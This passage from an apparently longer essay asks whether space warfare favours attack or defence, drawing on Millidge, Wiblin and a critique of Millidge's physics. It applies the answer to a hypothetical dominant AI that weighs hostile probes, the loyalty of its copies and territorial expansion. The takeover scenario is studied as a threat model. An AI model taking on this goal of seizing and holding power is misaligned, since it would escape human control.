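reduction in the risk from rivals > new risk from the probes themselves

For example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a rival will eventually destroy the AI, and that hostile probes would halve that chance. If the probes also had a 1 percent chance of turning on their maker or provoking someone to retaliate, the total risk would rise to about 1.5 percent, and the AI would be safer without them.

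The probes could pose a considerable risk. They would have to copy themselves over many generations without close supervision, which are the conditions that most favour natural selection. Ivliev cites the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who warned that unrestrained self-copying probes could infect the whole galaxy and suggested that advanced civilisations might therefore avoid building them. A dominant AI could send probes that only observed and reported, but light delay would then limit how quickly it could respond to what they found.

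Our survival is some evidence against hostile probes nearby, because they could have destroyed life on Earth at any time in the past billion years. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since anyone able to consider it must live on a planet that survived. Probes might also wait for signs of technology before attacking, and humans have used radio for little more than a century.

### Whether attack or defence is easier

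Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders. Much depends on whether it takes more resources to attack or to defend. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is about a hypothetical war between two civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, that have both invented everything known physics allows. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, but warns that he is not a physicist. Wiblin presents the argument in detail and describes three kinds of weapon.

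An attacker could combine the power of a galaxy's stars into lasers. Wiblin puts the stars' total output at 10³⁵ watts, and tearing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat drifting in an unknown direction at one kilometre a second could be almost 17 light years from where the attacker saw it. Lasers would therefore be effective against stars and planets, which move predictably, but almost useless against habitats that changed course at random.

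Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light could steer towards a moving target. But light from the launch would arrive first, so a defender who saw it would have about 280,000 years to prepare for a projectile travelling at 90 percent of light speed. The defender could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Changing its sideways speed by one metre a second, a thousand years before impact, would make it miss by 32 million kilometres unless it had enough fuel to correct its course. This could take far less energy than launching the projectile.

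Invasion ships also have to carry fuel for braking, as an extract from Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion probe that brakes from 80 percent of light speed weighs 500,000 times as much at launch as its cargo. Its exhaust would also reveal its position while braking. A 30-gram replicator would be more dangerous than a warship, because it could build an army from local material if it landed unnoticed. A defender would need sensors throughout its galaxy to find such machines early.

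Millidge recommends that defenders spread across billions of moving habitats, so that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Conquest would then use more resources than it gained. Wiblin concludes that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another. Invasion could still be worthwhile for an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake, or against a defender that is still young and concentrated around a few stars.

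An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds nine problems with Millidge's physics. The largest is that Millidge underestimates how much a laser beam spreads by a factor of about ten billion. By the standard formula, focusing one-micrometre infrared light on a spot 300 kilometres wide in Andromeda takes a mirror or array about 100 million kilometres across. The underestimate makes attack look easier than it is, so correcting it would strengthen the case for defence. The critique accepts that Millidge's main conclusion may still be correct.

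The analysis covers only weapons we can imagine using known physics, which is a larger uncertainty. It also considers two equally powerful galaxies, whereas an attacker with a thousand galaxies could use far more energy than it took from one victim, and might do so if it expected the victim to become a threat. The advantage of defence also depends on distance. Within one planetary system, signals take minutes or hours, so an attacker would have up-to-date information and a defender would have little warning.

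This difference would affect a dominant AI's control over its own territory. Around one star, it could probably defeat any copy whose goals had changed. If the copies running another galaxy changed their goals and prepared their defences, it might never retake that galaxy. An AI that spread to other galaxies would then depend on its copies staying loyal, since it could not count on forcing them to obey.

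If defenders can hold what they have, the first civilisation to settle a galaxy will probably keep it. Delay would then lose a dominant AI more territory than it would in an empty universe. Suppose the AI and its neighbours on every side expand at the same speed, and would meet in a billion years if the AI started now. If it starts a million years late, the borders form closer to its home and it loses about 0.15 percent of its territory, compared with the 0.02 percent that Ord calculates from the expansion of space alone. If it starts 100 million years late, it loses about 14 percent instead of 2 percent.
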